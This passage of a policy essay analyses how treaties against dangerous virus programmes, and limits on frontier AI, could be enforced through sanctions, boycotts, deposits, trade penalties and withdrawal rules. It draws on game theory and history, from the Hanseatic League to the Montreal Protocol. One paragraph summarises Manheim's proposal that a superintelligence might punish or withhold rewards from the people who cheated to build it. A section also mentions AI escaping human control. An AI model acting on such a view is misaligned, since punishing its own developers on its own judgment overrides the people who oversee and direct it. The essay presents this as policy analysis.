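Without punishment for staying out, a member is $2 billion better off not joining the sanctions, whatever the others do. If the game lasted only a year, no member would impose sanctions, and all ten would be worse off than if they had acted together.

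When the game repeats, members can respond to what others did the year before. A threat to drop the sanctions altogether if anyone stays out is hard to believe, because the nine who took part would still gain $6 billion each by continuing them, and stopping would reward the violator.

A threat against the shirker alone is more credible. Suppose each of the other nine members withdraws trade benefits worth $0.5 billion from it the following year, for a total loss of $4.5 billion. Even if the shirker discounts that loss by 10 percent because it comes a year later, the loss is still worth about $4 billion to it, twice what it saved by shirking.

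Punishing the shirker also costs each of the other members money, say $0.2 billion, so they too are tempted to shirk, though less strongly. They will punish if refusing to do so also counts as shirking, because a member that refused would save $0.2 billion but lose about $4 billion. This works only if governments expect at least five of the nine to punish. If they expect fewer, each does better by staying out, and nobody has a reason to punish anyone.

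### Why the duty can decay

In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a computer simulation to test a duty to punish cheats. Twenty players could cheat, punish cheats, and punish those who saw cheating but let it pass. The behaviour of the most successful players then spread to the next generation. Axelrod ran the simulation five times, for 100 generations each, and each time the players almost stopped cheating.

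In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) ran Axelrod's metanorms model, in which players can punish both cheats and those who fail to punish cheats. They ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations and found that cheating usually won in the end. When cheating is rare, players who would not punish it are seldom caught, so they do as well as everyone else. The willingness to punish can then fade unnoticed, leaving too few players to resist when cheating returns. Surprisingly, when Galan and Izquierdo made cheating more than three times as rewarding, the rule against it survived in almost every run. Players cheated a little more often, which gave the others more chances to catch those who did not punish.

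Axelrod also made the penalty for failing to punish as large as the penalty for cheating. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the penalty for failing to punish to a tenth of that size, which they considered more realistic, the rule collapsed quickly. Governments may be reluctant to treat a friendly country that keeps trading with a violator as harshly as the violator.

The result is a warning for catastrophic-risk rules, where breaches should be rare, although simulated players, unlike governments, cannot write treaties or remember past promises. If a government first runs a forbidden virus programme thirty years after the treaty takes effect, no member will have had to prove that it would pay for sanctions. *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024) describes the same difficulty, which is that when there is nobody to punish, members who would punish look the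 same as those who would not. Its model also includes punishers who pay a sanctioning institution in advance, whether or not anyone cheats. A treaty could use yearly payments of this kind to find out which members still accept the duty.

A harsher penalty is not always better, because punishment takes resources from both sides. A group can contribute more to a common cause and still end up poorer, as *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) points out. In the ten-member game, members need to take a little over $2 billion from a shirker, and anything beyond that is useful only as a margin for error.

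### Merchant guilds and the Hanseatic League

Medieval merchants had no common government to enforce a ruler's promise to protect foreign traders. The ruler could still rob them or let others do so. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argued in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* that merchant guilds made such promises believable by organising boycotts.

Greif (2006), in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, explains why a single victim's boycott was too weak. In the model, the total value of a city's trade rises with the number of merchants up to a peak, where losing a few merchants barely reduces the city's income. The city can therefore cheat a few at almost no loss, even if they stay away afterward. If all merchants leave, it loses all its income from trade. Suppose the city collects 10 percent of the value of trade in taxes and spends 4 percent on protecting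 merchants. By cheating them all, it saves the 4 percent once but then loses its 6 percent profit in every later year.

But a boycott also tempts merchants to break it. As merchants leave, the city values the remaining ones more, so it can offer them excellent terms and has good reason to keep its word. A guild therefore needed a way to stop its own members from breaking the boycott. Many guilds controlled trade in their home towns and could exclude a merchant who did so. Flemish rules of 1240 barred such a merchant from selling, lodging or eating with the others. To punish those who failed to punish him, the rules also fined anyone who ignored this ban five shillings.

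Any German trader in Bruges could join the German merchants' local office, the Kontor, but at first it had no power over members once they went home. In 1280 the Germans and most other foreign merchants moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg. Bruges negotiated for two years and won them back. It then respected the rights of the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but went on mistreating the Germans.

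In 1284, the German towns found a way to discipline members that refused to join an embargo. During a dispute with Norway over a plundered ship, they stopped exports of grain, flour, vegetables and beer, and Norway gave in after a famine. The merchants of Bremen refused to take part, so the other towns shut them out of every Kontor (trading post abroad). Expelling a town in this way became known as *Verhansung*. When the Germans boycotted Bruges again from 1307 to 1309, they did it alone and succeeded. Greif attributes this success to their new ability to discipline one another.

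In 1358 the towns, by then calling themselves the German Hanse (the Hanseatic League), boycotted Bruges again and threatened to permanently exclude any town or merchant that disobeyed. Bruges tried to break the boycott by offering trading privileges to several cities. Kampen, a non-member, accepted, but Cologne, a member, refused. Grain ran short, and by the summer of 1360 the Flemish had accepted almost all the league's demands, according to Museumsfernsehen's *Proclamation of the Trade Boycott of Flanders*.

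The Hanseatic League had little formal authority over its members. Many towns skipped its assemblies, whose decisions did not legally bind individual cities, according to Wikipedia's *Hanseatic League*. Towns obeyed because membership was valuable and the other towns could revoke it. They had less reason to obey when they found better opportunities elsewhere. Works in Progress' *The rise and fall of the Hanseatic League* (2025) dates the defections that broke up the coalition to a period of technological change.

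Economists disagree about how much internal discipline the boycotts needed. *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2011) notes that guilds usually boycotted a city only after it refused to compensate its victims. It shows that if a guild demands compensation as a condition for ending the dispute, each merchant can have a selfish reason to stay away until the city pays. The guild then has to spread information but doesn't have to coerce anyone. The paper also mentions a theory from Roberta Dessi and Sheilagh Ogilvie that guilds colluded with rulers to restrict trade at everyone else's expense.

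Bremen's expulsion suggests that self-interest was not always enough to make members take part in a boycott. It would probably be even weaker in the virus case, because the merchants wanted their own goods and privileges back, while a safer world also benefits countries that break the boycott. Besides using exclusion, the league posted ships in the Danish straits during the Norwegian dispute to stop German smugglers.

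### The imperial ban

The Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of several hundred mostly German territories, gave its members a legal duty to enforce its peace. In 1495, King Maximilian and the empire's princes and cities outlawed private war and founded a supreme court. A prince or city that broke the peace could be put under the imperial ban. Others could then attack the offender or seize its property without being punished, and nobody was allowed to help it.

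The empire had no standing army to carry out the ban, and its attempt at a common tax failed (German History in Documents and Images). It relied instead on regional groups of territories called circles, of which there were six in 1500 and ten from 1512 (Hartmann 1997). An ordinance of 1555 set out how the circles should raise troops against peacebreakers and let a circle that was too weak call on its neighbours. The Imperial Diet, the assembly of the estates, had renewed and amended the ordinance seven times by 1594. The Diet invoked it again in 1654, after warring parties had abused territories along the Rhine and in Westphalia (text in German History in Documents and Images).

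The system could work against a small offender, but it gave the enforcer dangerous freedom. In 1607 the emperor placed the city of Donauwörth under the imperial ban after Protestants there attacked a Catholic procession. The city belonged to the Swabian circle, which had a Protestant leader, so the emperor chose the Catholic duke of Bavaria to enforce the ban. The duke occupied the city and kept it as security for his expenses. Several Protestant princes formed a defensive alliance the following year. A duty to enforce therefore needs a rule about who pays, or the enforcer may take the offender's property to cover its expenses.

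Larger offenders could resist. In January 1757 the Diet voted for military action against Prussia, which had invaded Saxony. That November the Prussians routed the army of the circles and its French allies at Rossbach.

In Magdeburg's case, other cities could also enforce part of the ban peacefully, by seeking legal advice elsewhere. Charles V imposed the ban in 1547 and forbade cities in Catholic areas to consult Magdeburg's judges, whose advice on town law had been influential across central Europe. The judges stopped work for a time in 1549. A new bench opened in 1554, but according to Magdeburg Law's *July 27, 1547*, it never recovered its former role, although the emperor's successor lifted the ban in 1562.

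### Binding orders and advance laws

Hathaway and Shapiro recommend making exclusion mandatory when it is costly to the countries that impose it. Their example is Libya, which other governments suspected of bombing an American airliner over Scotland in 1988 and a French one over Niger in 1989. Sanctions by the United Kingdom, Chad and Niger alone would have had little effect on Libya. In 1992 the Security Council ordered all UN members to impose sanctions, and in 1999 Libya handed over two suspects for trial.

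Members had begun to abandon the sanctions before then. In June 1998 the Organization of African Unity announced that its members would stop obeying the ban on flights to Libya unless the United States and Britain accepted a trial in a neutral country. The two governments agreed that August to a trial in the Netherlands. The sanctions had led to a compromise. The order had kept most countries complying for six years, but it could not do so indefinitely.

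A government can't carry out a binding order to freeze accounts or stop cargoes unless its own law allows it. Some countries have long had such laws. Britain's United Nations Act of 1946, for example, lets ministers put the Security Council's economic measures into effect by order, without a new act of Parliament. The virus treaty could require every country to pass such a law before joining. This would remove a common excuse for delay and show, before any breach, which governments take the duty seriously.

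### Sharing the losses

Sanctions would hurt some League members more than others, so under Article 16 of the Covenant members promised to support one another to keep the losses small, and to help any member that the violator singled out for retaliation. When they imposed sanctions on Italy in 1935, they agreed to buy more from countries that lost exports as a result. Yugoslavia, for which Italy had been a major market, received only modest trade concessions and increasingly exported to Germany instead.

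Article 49 of the UN Charter requires members to help one another carry out the Security Council's measures, but doesn't specify what help they must give. Article 50 gives a country with special economic problems caused by those measures the right to consult the Council, but no right to money. After the Council imposed its embargo on Iraq in 1990, 21 countries asked for help under this article. Most of the aid came from a separate group of donors and went to Egypt, Jordan and Turkey, whose support the American-led coalition especially needed.

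A fixed formula would be fairer, and it might be affordable. Chowdhry and colleagues calculated how much money coalition members would have to transfer among themselves for each to lose the same share of its welfare. The total was $591 million for the 2012 sanctions on Iran and $4.8 billion for the 2014 sanctions on Russia. Lithuania would have received 0.64 percent of its GDP and Estonia 0.37 percent, and the United States would have contributed the most. Julian Hinz, one of the economists, said in a press release on the science news service idw that such a mechanism could make coalitions more durable. He and his colleagues concede in their CEPR article that it would be difficult to set up. The transfers needed for a full embargo on a large economy would also be far larger.

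A deposit could stop a rich member from shirking, whereas compensation only makes sanctions easier to bear. Suppose each of the coalition's ten members pays $3 billion into a fund every year, and the fund returns the money only to those that impose sanctions. If everyone else takes part, taking part is still worth $7 billion to a member, while staying out is now worth $6 billion. If nobody else acts, a member that takes part loses $2 billion and one that stays out loses $3 billion. Taking part is therefore better by $1 billion whatever the others do, so members no longer have to guess whether enough of them will punish a shirker.

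The fund could use forfeited deposits to compensate the countries that lose most. Its weak point is management, because if members voted on refunds, a large group of shirkers could return the money to themselves. An independent trustee would therefore have to apply the refund rule. The largest economies might also refuse to deposit enough money for the threat of losing it to matter.

### Secondary sanctions

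Secondary sanctions can also hold a coalition together. They make a foreign bank or trader choose between the violator's market and the much larger market of the country imposing the sanctions. Most will give up the violator's market, even if their own government would rather stay neutral.

When the United States threatened to penalize foreign banks over Iranian oil in 2012, it exempted banks whose countries significantly reduced their purchases. It reviewed each exemption every 180 days. Japan and ten European Union countries received the first exemptions that March. This let oil importers join the sanctions gradually, which is easier for a government than stopping its purchases at once.

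The disadvantage of secondary sanctions is that one powerful country decides whom to punish. In August 2025 the United States added a 25 percent tariff to Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil, but not to Chinese goods, though China was buying more. Allies may also resist. When American laws threatened European companies over their business with Cuba, Iran and Libya in 1996, the European Union forbade its companies to comply. The virus treaty could reduce this resentment by allowing secondary sanctions only after a court ruling and applying the same list of penalties to companies from every country.

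### Opting out and renewing

A treaty that allows no exceptions may deter the countries it most needs, but one that allows them too easily can end up requiring little. The European Union has a compromise for its foreign policy decisions, most of which require unanimity. A government can abstain and declare that it will not apply a decision, but it must accept that the decision binds the Union and must not obstruct it. The decision fails if the governments making such declarations represent at least a third of the member states and a third of the Union's population.

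Under the virus treaty, an exemption from enforcement duties should at least not save the exempt government money. For example, a member that couldn't afford to stop buying the violator's gas could pay into the common fund instead. No member should be exempt from the ban on selling laboratory equipment, because a single supplier could keep the programme going.

When coalition members have to renew their commitment regularly, each can demand something in return for its agreement, as the European sanctions on Russia show. The main economic sanctions ran for six months at a time, and every government had to agree to each extension. In January 2025 Hungary held up the renewal until it received assurances about its energy supplies. The sanctions survived each of these votes for more than a decade, but the need for unanimity made them a regular subject of bargaining.

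In December 2025 the European Union removed the six-month renewal deadline from its freeze on the Russian central bank's reserves. It used emergency economic powers that required only a qualified majority (55 percent of members, representing 65 percent of the population), so Hungary and Slovakia, which voted against, could not block the change. A treaty could avoid renewal deadlines from the start by keeping penalties in force until the court finds that the violator has complied.

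### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

Members also need protection when the violator retaliates against one of them. In late 2021, after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name, Chinese customs stopped clearing Lithuanian goods, and companies from other European countries came under pressure to stop using Lithuanian parts. The European Union had no quick way to respond.

The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, is meant to protect its members from economic coercion. The European Commission first examines whether a foreign government is using trade or investment to force a policy change. The member governments then decide by qualified majority whether this is coercion, so the foreign government can't block the decision by winning over a single member. If talks fail, the Union can raise tariffs, restrict services and investment, or exclude the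 country's companies from public contracts. This is stronger than the League of Nations' promise to help members resist retaliation, because it specifies who decides and what the response may be.

The Union did not use the instrument in its first two years. In January 2026 the United States threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed its attempt to acquire Greenland, and France called for the Union to use the instrument. President Trump withdrew the threat before the Union had to decide whether to do so. The possibility of a joint response may have influenced him, as may falling share prices and opposition in Washington. The procedure can also take several months, which is a long time for a small country that has lost its main market.

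### Conflicts that members did not choose

The main objection to a duty agreed in advance is that it can pull a country into a quarrel it would otherwise have avoided. Sweden feared this about the League of Nations' blockades. An economic duty is less dangerous than a military alliance, but the violator may respond to both in the same way.

Members may also question whose rules they are enforcing. Opinio Juris' *Outcasting as Inclusion and Exclusion*, a reply to Hathaway and Shapiro, describes how European jurists once used supposedly universal standards to exclude non-European peoples from the community of nations and justify colonising them. Powerful countries are still the least likely to be shut out. A poor country could reasonably refuse to promise sanctions against anyone a few great powers call an outlaw.

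These reasons justify limiting the duty, but not making participation voluntary. A voluntary coalition exposes its most willing members to retaliation, while a general duty spreads the risk and lets a small government tell an angry neighbour that it had no choice. Hathaway and Shapiro observe that systems involving uninjured countries almost always require a ruling before those countries act, since cooperation could otherwise break down in a series of reprisals. The virus treaty could also cap the losses any member must bear and restrict the duty to a short list of offences. A member could leave after a notice period, but it would still have to help enforce rulings made before it left.

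A public promise to punish may be useful even without this machinery. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a broad declaration that anyone who breaks an agreement on artificial superintelligence should lose more than they gained. Manheim intends the superintelligence itself to be the enforcer. If it shared human values and learned of the declaration, it might punish the people who had cheated to build it, or refuse to reward them. Knowing this beforehand, they would have less reason to cheat.

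This avoids second-order free riding, because punishing places no burden on any member. But it deters only those who expect their system to care about a promise made by others, not a government that expects the system to obey its orders alone. Manheim replies that such a system would be untrustworthy and disastrous for its creators too, but this would deter them only if they recognised the danger in time. He accepts that the declaration would not be enough to ensure safety and hopes it would change incentives slightly.

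The virus treaty has no such future enforcer, so a declaration would have to work through what governments expect of one another. In the ten-member game, members punish a shirker if they believe that at least five others will. A public pledge could create that belief, but it would be easy to break because it requires almost nothing of the governments that make it. Governments would have more reason to believe one another if each had already passed the necessary laws and paid its deposit.

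## Free riders and the incentive to join

A government that never joins the virus treaty pays no deposit, imposes no sanctions and admits no inspectors, but it still benefits from the safety that members create. Economists call such safety a public good, because no country can be excluded from it and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Within a country, the government can tax everyone to pay for public goods, but a treaty binds only the states that accept it, so its drafters have to make joining worthwhile.

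### Why large gains can produce small treaties

A voluntary treaty lasts only if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) defines these conditions as internal and external stability. Economists used the same test in 1983 to study price-fixing cartels, where each firm would like the others to keep prices high while it undercuts them.

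Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, calculated how many members such a treaty can sustain. Governments first decide whether to sign. The signatories then choose together whether to cooperate, and the other countries each choose alone. If *z* countries cooperate, each of them gets −*c* + *dz* and each of the others gets *bz*, where *c* is the cost of cooperating. In the simplest case, *b* equals *d*, the benefit that one country's cooperation brings to every country, including itself. Cooperating costs a country more than its own share of the benefit (*c* is greater than *d*), but every country is better off if all cooperate. The stable number of members is then the smallest whole number above *c*/*d*.

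Suppose ten identical states each have a dangerous virus programme. Closing a programme costs its owner $5 billion a year and gives every state $2 billion a year in safety. No state would close its programme alone, but if all ten closed theirs, each would gain $15 billion a year (ten times $2 billion, minus $5 billion).

A treaty would still stop at three members, who would gain $1 billion each. If one of them left, the other two would each lose $1 billion by carrying on, so they would reopen their laboratories and the country that left would gain nothing. A fourth country would gain $3 billion as a member but $6 billion as an outsider. The table shows what happens when the benefit is smaller and the cost stays at $5 billion.

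| Benefit of each closure to every state | Stable number of members | Total gain if all ten joined | Total gain from the stable treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$2 billion** | 3 | $150 billion | $45 billion |
| **$0.9 billion** | 6 | $40 billion | $24 billion |
| **$0.55 billion** | 10 | $5 billion | $5 billion |

All ten countries join only when the treaty is barely worth having. Members can punish a departure only by giving up the treaty themselves, and they won't do that while they still benefit from it. In the first row, if one of ten members left, the other nine would carry on, and the leaver would gain $18 billion instead of $15 billion. Barrett concludes that countries are least able to sustain full cooperation when they need it most, which is discouraging for catastrophic risks.

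Countries would still free ride even if every treaty member obeyed the rules. The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states mostly keep treaties without the threat of sanctions, and critics replied that this is because most treaties demand so little. Barrett assumed in his model that every signatory keeps its word, and still found that few countries join, because no rule of international law obliges them to sign. Much of the machinery for punishing members is therefore wasted if the most dangerous countries stay outside.

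The model leaves out a good deal, including the differences between real countries. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* cites research in which large coalitions of unlike countries are stable only if some members contribute little. In *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021) found that a coalition can be large, and grow, if its members cooperate only partly. Partial cooperation is a sensible way to begin cutting emissions, but a partial ban on pandemic viruses would be much less useful.

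### A trade penalty on outsiders

Treaty members can use trade to punish an outsider without giving up the treaty. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) models a treaty whose members supply a public good, trade freely with one another and put tariffs on everyone else.

In the first version of the ten-state example, a country saves $3 billion a year by staying out, because it avoids the $5 billion cost but loses the $2 billion benefit it would get from its own closure. Suppose that each member's tariff costs an outsider $0.8 billion a year and costs the member nothing. If *k* other countries have joined, joining pays when 0.8*k* is greater than 3, so at least four others must have joined. If outsiders retaliate with tariffs that do equal harm, a member also loses $0.8 billion a year for each country still outside. Joining then pays only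 when 0.8 × (2*k* − 9) is greater than 3, so at least seven others must have joined.

| Other countries already in the treaty | Gain from joining, no retaliation | Gain from joining, with retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | −$3.0 billion | −$10.2 billion |
| **3** | −$0.6 billion | −$5.4 billion |
| **4** | $0.2 billion | −$3.8 billion |
| **6** | $1.8 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| **7** | $2.6 billion | $1.0 billion |
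| **9** | $4.2 billion | $4.2 billion |

Without retaliation, once five countries are members, none of them wants to leave and every outsider wants to join, so the treaty grows to ten. With retaliation, it needs eight members before this happens. A treaty that starts with three attracts nobody in either case. The tariff must also cost an outsider at least about $0.33 billion per member, or even nine members couldn't persuade the tenth country to join.

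When outsiders can retaliate, joining is worthwhile in this model only if more than half of the other countries join. A government that thinks each of the others is as likely to stay out as to join will therefore stay out, even though every country would be better off if they all joined. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest a minimum participation clause, under which the treaty and its tariffs take effect only after enough countries have signed. Signing early then carries no risk, because a country has no obligations until enough others have signed.

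An experiment tested this with students at two German universities, who played in groups of five for small sums of money. In some groups, a single player could make everyone play the version with tariffs. In others, that version began only if three or four players voted for it, and those who voted for it then had to contribute. There were 20 groups in each condition.

| | Any one player can start the tariffs | Enough players must commit first |
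|---|---|---|
| **Trade is worth a lot (three players needed)** | 19 groups tried it; 15 succeeded | 19 tried it; almost all succeeded |
| **Trade is worth less (four players needed)** | All 20 tried it; fewer than half succeeded | 15 tried it and succeeded |

The behavior of students risking a few euros is weak evidence of how governments would act, but the results fit the theory. A minimum membership requirement stopped some groups from trying, and it protected those that did try from a costly failure.

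### The climate club

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, applied the idea to the world economy. Club members would each put a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The simulation divided the world into 15 regions and combined four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10 percent. A computer program searched for a membership in which no group of regions could do better by joining or leaving together.

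| Minimum carbon price per tonne | Result without a tariff | Result with a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| **$12.50 or $25** | Nobody joins | Full participation from a tariff of around 2 or 3 percent |
| **$50** | Nobody joins | Over 90 percent of the possible gains at 5 percent, though two regions stay out even at 6 percent |
| **$100** | Nobody joins | Some regions stay out even at 10 percent |

The club fails at $100 because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the harm from a given tariff stays the same. Across all the combinations with a tariff, Canada joined in 88 percent, the United States in 70 percent, China in 63 percent and coal-dependent South Africa in 45 percent. When Nordhaus started the simulation with the members of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that had no penalty for staying out, the coalition always collapsed.

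For the United States, most of the incentive a tariff creates to join the club comes from being able to charge it to countries that stay outside. With a $25 carbon price, all other rich countries in the club and no tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With a 4 percent tariff, it would be $44.1 billion a year better off inside. Of the $52.3 billion difference, $15.6 billion is harm it avoids by joining, and $36.7 billion is what it gains by charging tariffs on the remaining outsiders.

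Most of the incentive therefore depends on outsiders paying the tariff without retaliating. Nordhaus assumes that governments would first amend trade law to forbid retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg don't find a promise not to retaliate credible, because countries keep their own tariffs low only when they expect others to do the same. *Trade sanctions and the stability of climate coalitions* suggests that a club must also start large, because sanctions can enlarge a coalition that is already big, but retaliation may break up a small one. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, found that even a full embargo on free riders could be unnecessary, useless or harmful, depending partly on how much countries differ.

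Later models support the basic idea, but with harsher penalties or smaller benefits. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* estimates that a club could achieve 33 percent of the ideal reduction in carbon emissions if the European Union started it alone, and 68 percent if the United States and China were also founders. Bourany (2024) calculates that the best club would have a carbon tax of $110 a tonne and a 50 percent tariff on non-members, far above the rates Nordhaus tried. Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran would still stay out.

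### The Montreal Protocol

The best real example of a trade penalty on non-members is in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Twenty-four countries negotiated it in 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. At least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had to ratify it before it could take effect, which it did in January 1989.

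Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members in stages. Members stopped importing CFCs from them in 1990 and stopped exporting CFCs to them in 1993. In 1993 the ban also began to cover products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners and most aerosols. The negotiators had also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics. The members decided this was impractical, partly because customs officers couldn't tell from a finished product whether its circuit boards had been cleaned with CFCs. A non-member that proved it was obeying the treaty's limits could keep trading.

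Staying out of the treaty became less attractive as more countries joined, because a CFC producer outside it could sell only to the shrinking number of other non-members. Every member of the United Nations had joined by September 2009. The treaty's members had agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by the mid-1990s and almost everywhere else by 2010.

The Montreal Protocol's trade ban probably does not explain why the rich countries joined. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals would cost the United States about $21 billion over the long run and bring it benefits of more than $1.3 trillion even if no other country acted, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Barrett argues that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals on its own. Substitutes also arrived quickly. DuPont, the largest producer,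 announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

Poorer countries had less to gain and feared the cost of new equipment. The treaty gave them ten extra years, and in 1990 the rich members created a fund to pay the poorer countries' additional costs. The rich members promised $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if other large developing countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The money may have mattered more to them than the trade ban.

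The ban probably mattered most to middle-income exporters. South Korea, which sold cars and refrigerators abroad, joined in 1992, just before the restrictions on products began. Barrett and Dannenberg also cite a 2015 statistical study by Ulrich Wagner, which found that, because of the trade restrictions, early ratifications caused other countries to ratify.

Cheap substitutes and trade penalties reinforced each other. If a substitute cut the cost of cooperating in the ten-state example from $5 billion to $3 billion, a country would save only $1 billion by staying out. Joining would then be worthwhile with two other members instead of four, if outsiders didn't retaliate. The virus treaty could get the same effect by helping laboratories adopt safer ways to study disease. This would win over scientists who want vaccines, but it wouldn't persuade a government that wants a weapon.

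### Europe's carbon border charge

The European Union is now testing a milder penalty. Its carbon border charge covers imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must pay the European carbon price for the emissions from making these goods, minus any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. From October 2023 they only had to report the emissions, and the charge itself took effect in January 2026.

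The first year has produced little evidence about emissions, partly because importers can't buy the certificates for their 2026 imports until February 2027. The political effects are easier to see. Turkey passed a law in 2025 to create its own carbon market, and China extended its market to steel, cement and aluminium. Both governments had other reasons to act, but the deduction gave them a reason to collect the money themselves instead of letting Europe collect it. Russia has challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization. In August 2025, as part of a trade deal, the European Commission promised the United States to work on more flexible rules.

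The carbon border charge covers only goods that cross the border, and it was never meant to punish countries for not joining. Nordhaus points out that the United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so a tax on the carbon in its exports would barely affect its power stations. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* finds that even the best possible border taxes of this kind achieve only 3.4 percent of what a worldwide carbon price would. The problem would be worse for a virus treaty, because a secret weapons laboratory exports nothing.

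### Paying countries to join

Members can also reward countries for joining. The cost of rewards is highest when everyone joins, whereas penalties then don't have to be imposed at all. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) found that, in a climate model, sharing technology with members and imposing sanctions on outsiders held together coalitions of similar size. Sharing left countries better off overall, but sanctions cut emissions more.

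The order of rewards and penalties may also matter. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* finds that it is best to start with rewards and switch to penalties once enough countries cooperate. This matches the ten-state example, in which a tariff by three members has little force. The virus treaty could offer its first members vaccines, disease surveillance and modern laboratory equipment, and introduce the tariff only when it had enough members. Scher and colleagues would also start with rewards in their AI treaty, and keep economic sanctions for countries that need a stronger push.

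Money can also divide a coalition. Nordhaus imagines three regions that share a gain of 300 equally and decide by majority. Two of them can vote to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, so no agreement on the shares lasts. Agreeing on a fixed formula in advance would avoid some of this bargaining. Rewards for giving up a dangerous programme may also encourage a government to start one in order to collect the reward.

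### Access to middle powers' markets

Access to a market can serve as both a reward and a penalty. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an October 2026 article in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed using market access to make AI companies safer. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union would open their combined markets only to companies that met common safety requirements, including tests before release and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and incident reports, and could agree on a joint programme before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

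The group has begun to form. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that 20 countries and the European Union, led by Norway and Finland, have called for measures to control the most advanced AI models. The United Kingdom did not sign the statement, which does not commit anyone to closing a market.

The plan's main strength is that no great power has to agree to it. A rule about sales can change how companies develop their models everywhere, because building a separate product for every market is impractical, as Leicht acknowledges in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. But Leicht considers pursuing such leverage unrealistic and would rather see middle powers work on using AI well at home. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that a policy adviser said at a June meeting in Ottawa that "nothing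 would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development. The adviser took this as a reason to build a coalition.

A threat to shut out the leading AI models is weak if the buyers need the models more than the seller needs the buyers. A country that carried out the threat would put its own companies at a disadvantage, so each member would be tempted to let the models in quietly. The United States can also withhold the technology first. Brookings warns that a country dependent on foreign models and cloud services is exposed to such decisions. The Geneva Graduate Institute describes Pax Silica, an American-led coalition for chips, computing power and minerals, as making access conditional on political alignment.

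The threat of losing market access also can't restrain developers who don't sell their systems. A company could use a dangerous model internally to develop its successor, and a defence ministry doesn't need foreign customers. The proposal is therefore better suited to preventing careless commercial releases than secret or military projects.

### The terms of leaving

Internal stability depends on what happens to a country that leaves. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties normally allows a country to leave only if the other parties agree, or if the parties' intentions or the nature of the treaty imply a right to leave. Most treaties on weapons and the environment do have a withdrawal clause.

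| Treaty | Notice required | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty** | Three months, with reasons | North Korea, in 2003; many states dispute it |
| **Biological Weapons Convention** | Three months, with reasons | None |
| **Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty** | Six months, with reasons | United States, in 2002 |
| **Paris Agreement on climate change** | One year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
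| **Washington Naval Treaty** | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |

A notice period gives the other members time to negotiate or prepare. This worked once with North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the non-proliferation treaty in March 1993 but suspended the withdrawal after talks with the United States, a day before it was due to take effect. When North Korea left in January 2003, it claimed that it owed only the one remaining day of notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

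Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how withdrawal clauses should work in a treaty that caps the computing power used to train AI. Finke's concern is that an outsider could obtain enough chips to catch up with the members, who would then need to be free to respond. Finke would allow withdrawal only in extraordinary circumstances and recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a data centre for frontier AI so far took about that long. In an earlier study of 86 agreements, only about 28 percent had a notice period of four months or less. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

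Finke also wants the treaty to set out how its limits could end lawfully, since countries may be unwilling to give up the benefits of AI forever. During the first five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, which would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. The deadline encourages them to agree, but it also lets a government that wants to race wait for the treaty to expire.

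A short notice period helps a member that fears an outsider, but it helps a member that plans to break the rules just as much. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice and the surrender of chips, which is safer when a member plans to break the rules, provided the departing country obeys. Resigning could also let a violator avoid penalties. In the ten-state example, an outsider facing nine members loses $7.2 billion a year to tariffs. If members found guilty of a breach faced sanctions costing $60 billion, a violator could save most of that by resigning. The virus treaty should therefore keep penalties for earlier breaches in force after a country leaves, and also impose the non-member tariff.

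### When one country can cause the whole disaster

In the climate models, each country's contribution adds to the total, so if nine of ten equal countries stop emitting, they remove nine-tenths of the emissions. But a pandemic could still start in the tenth country's virus laboratories after the other nine have closed theirs.

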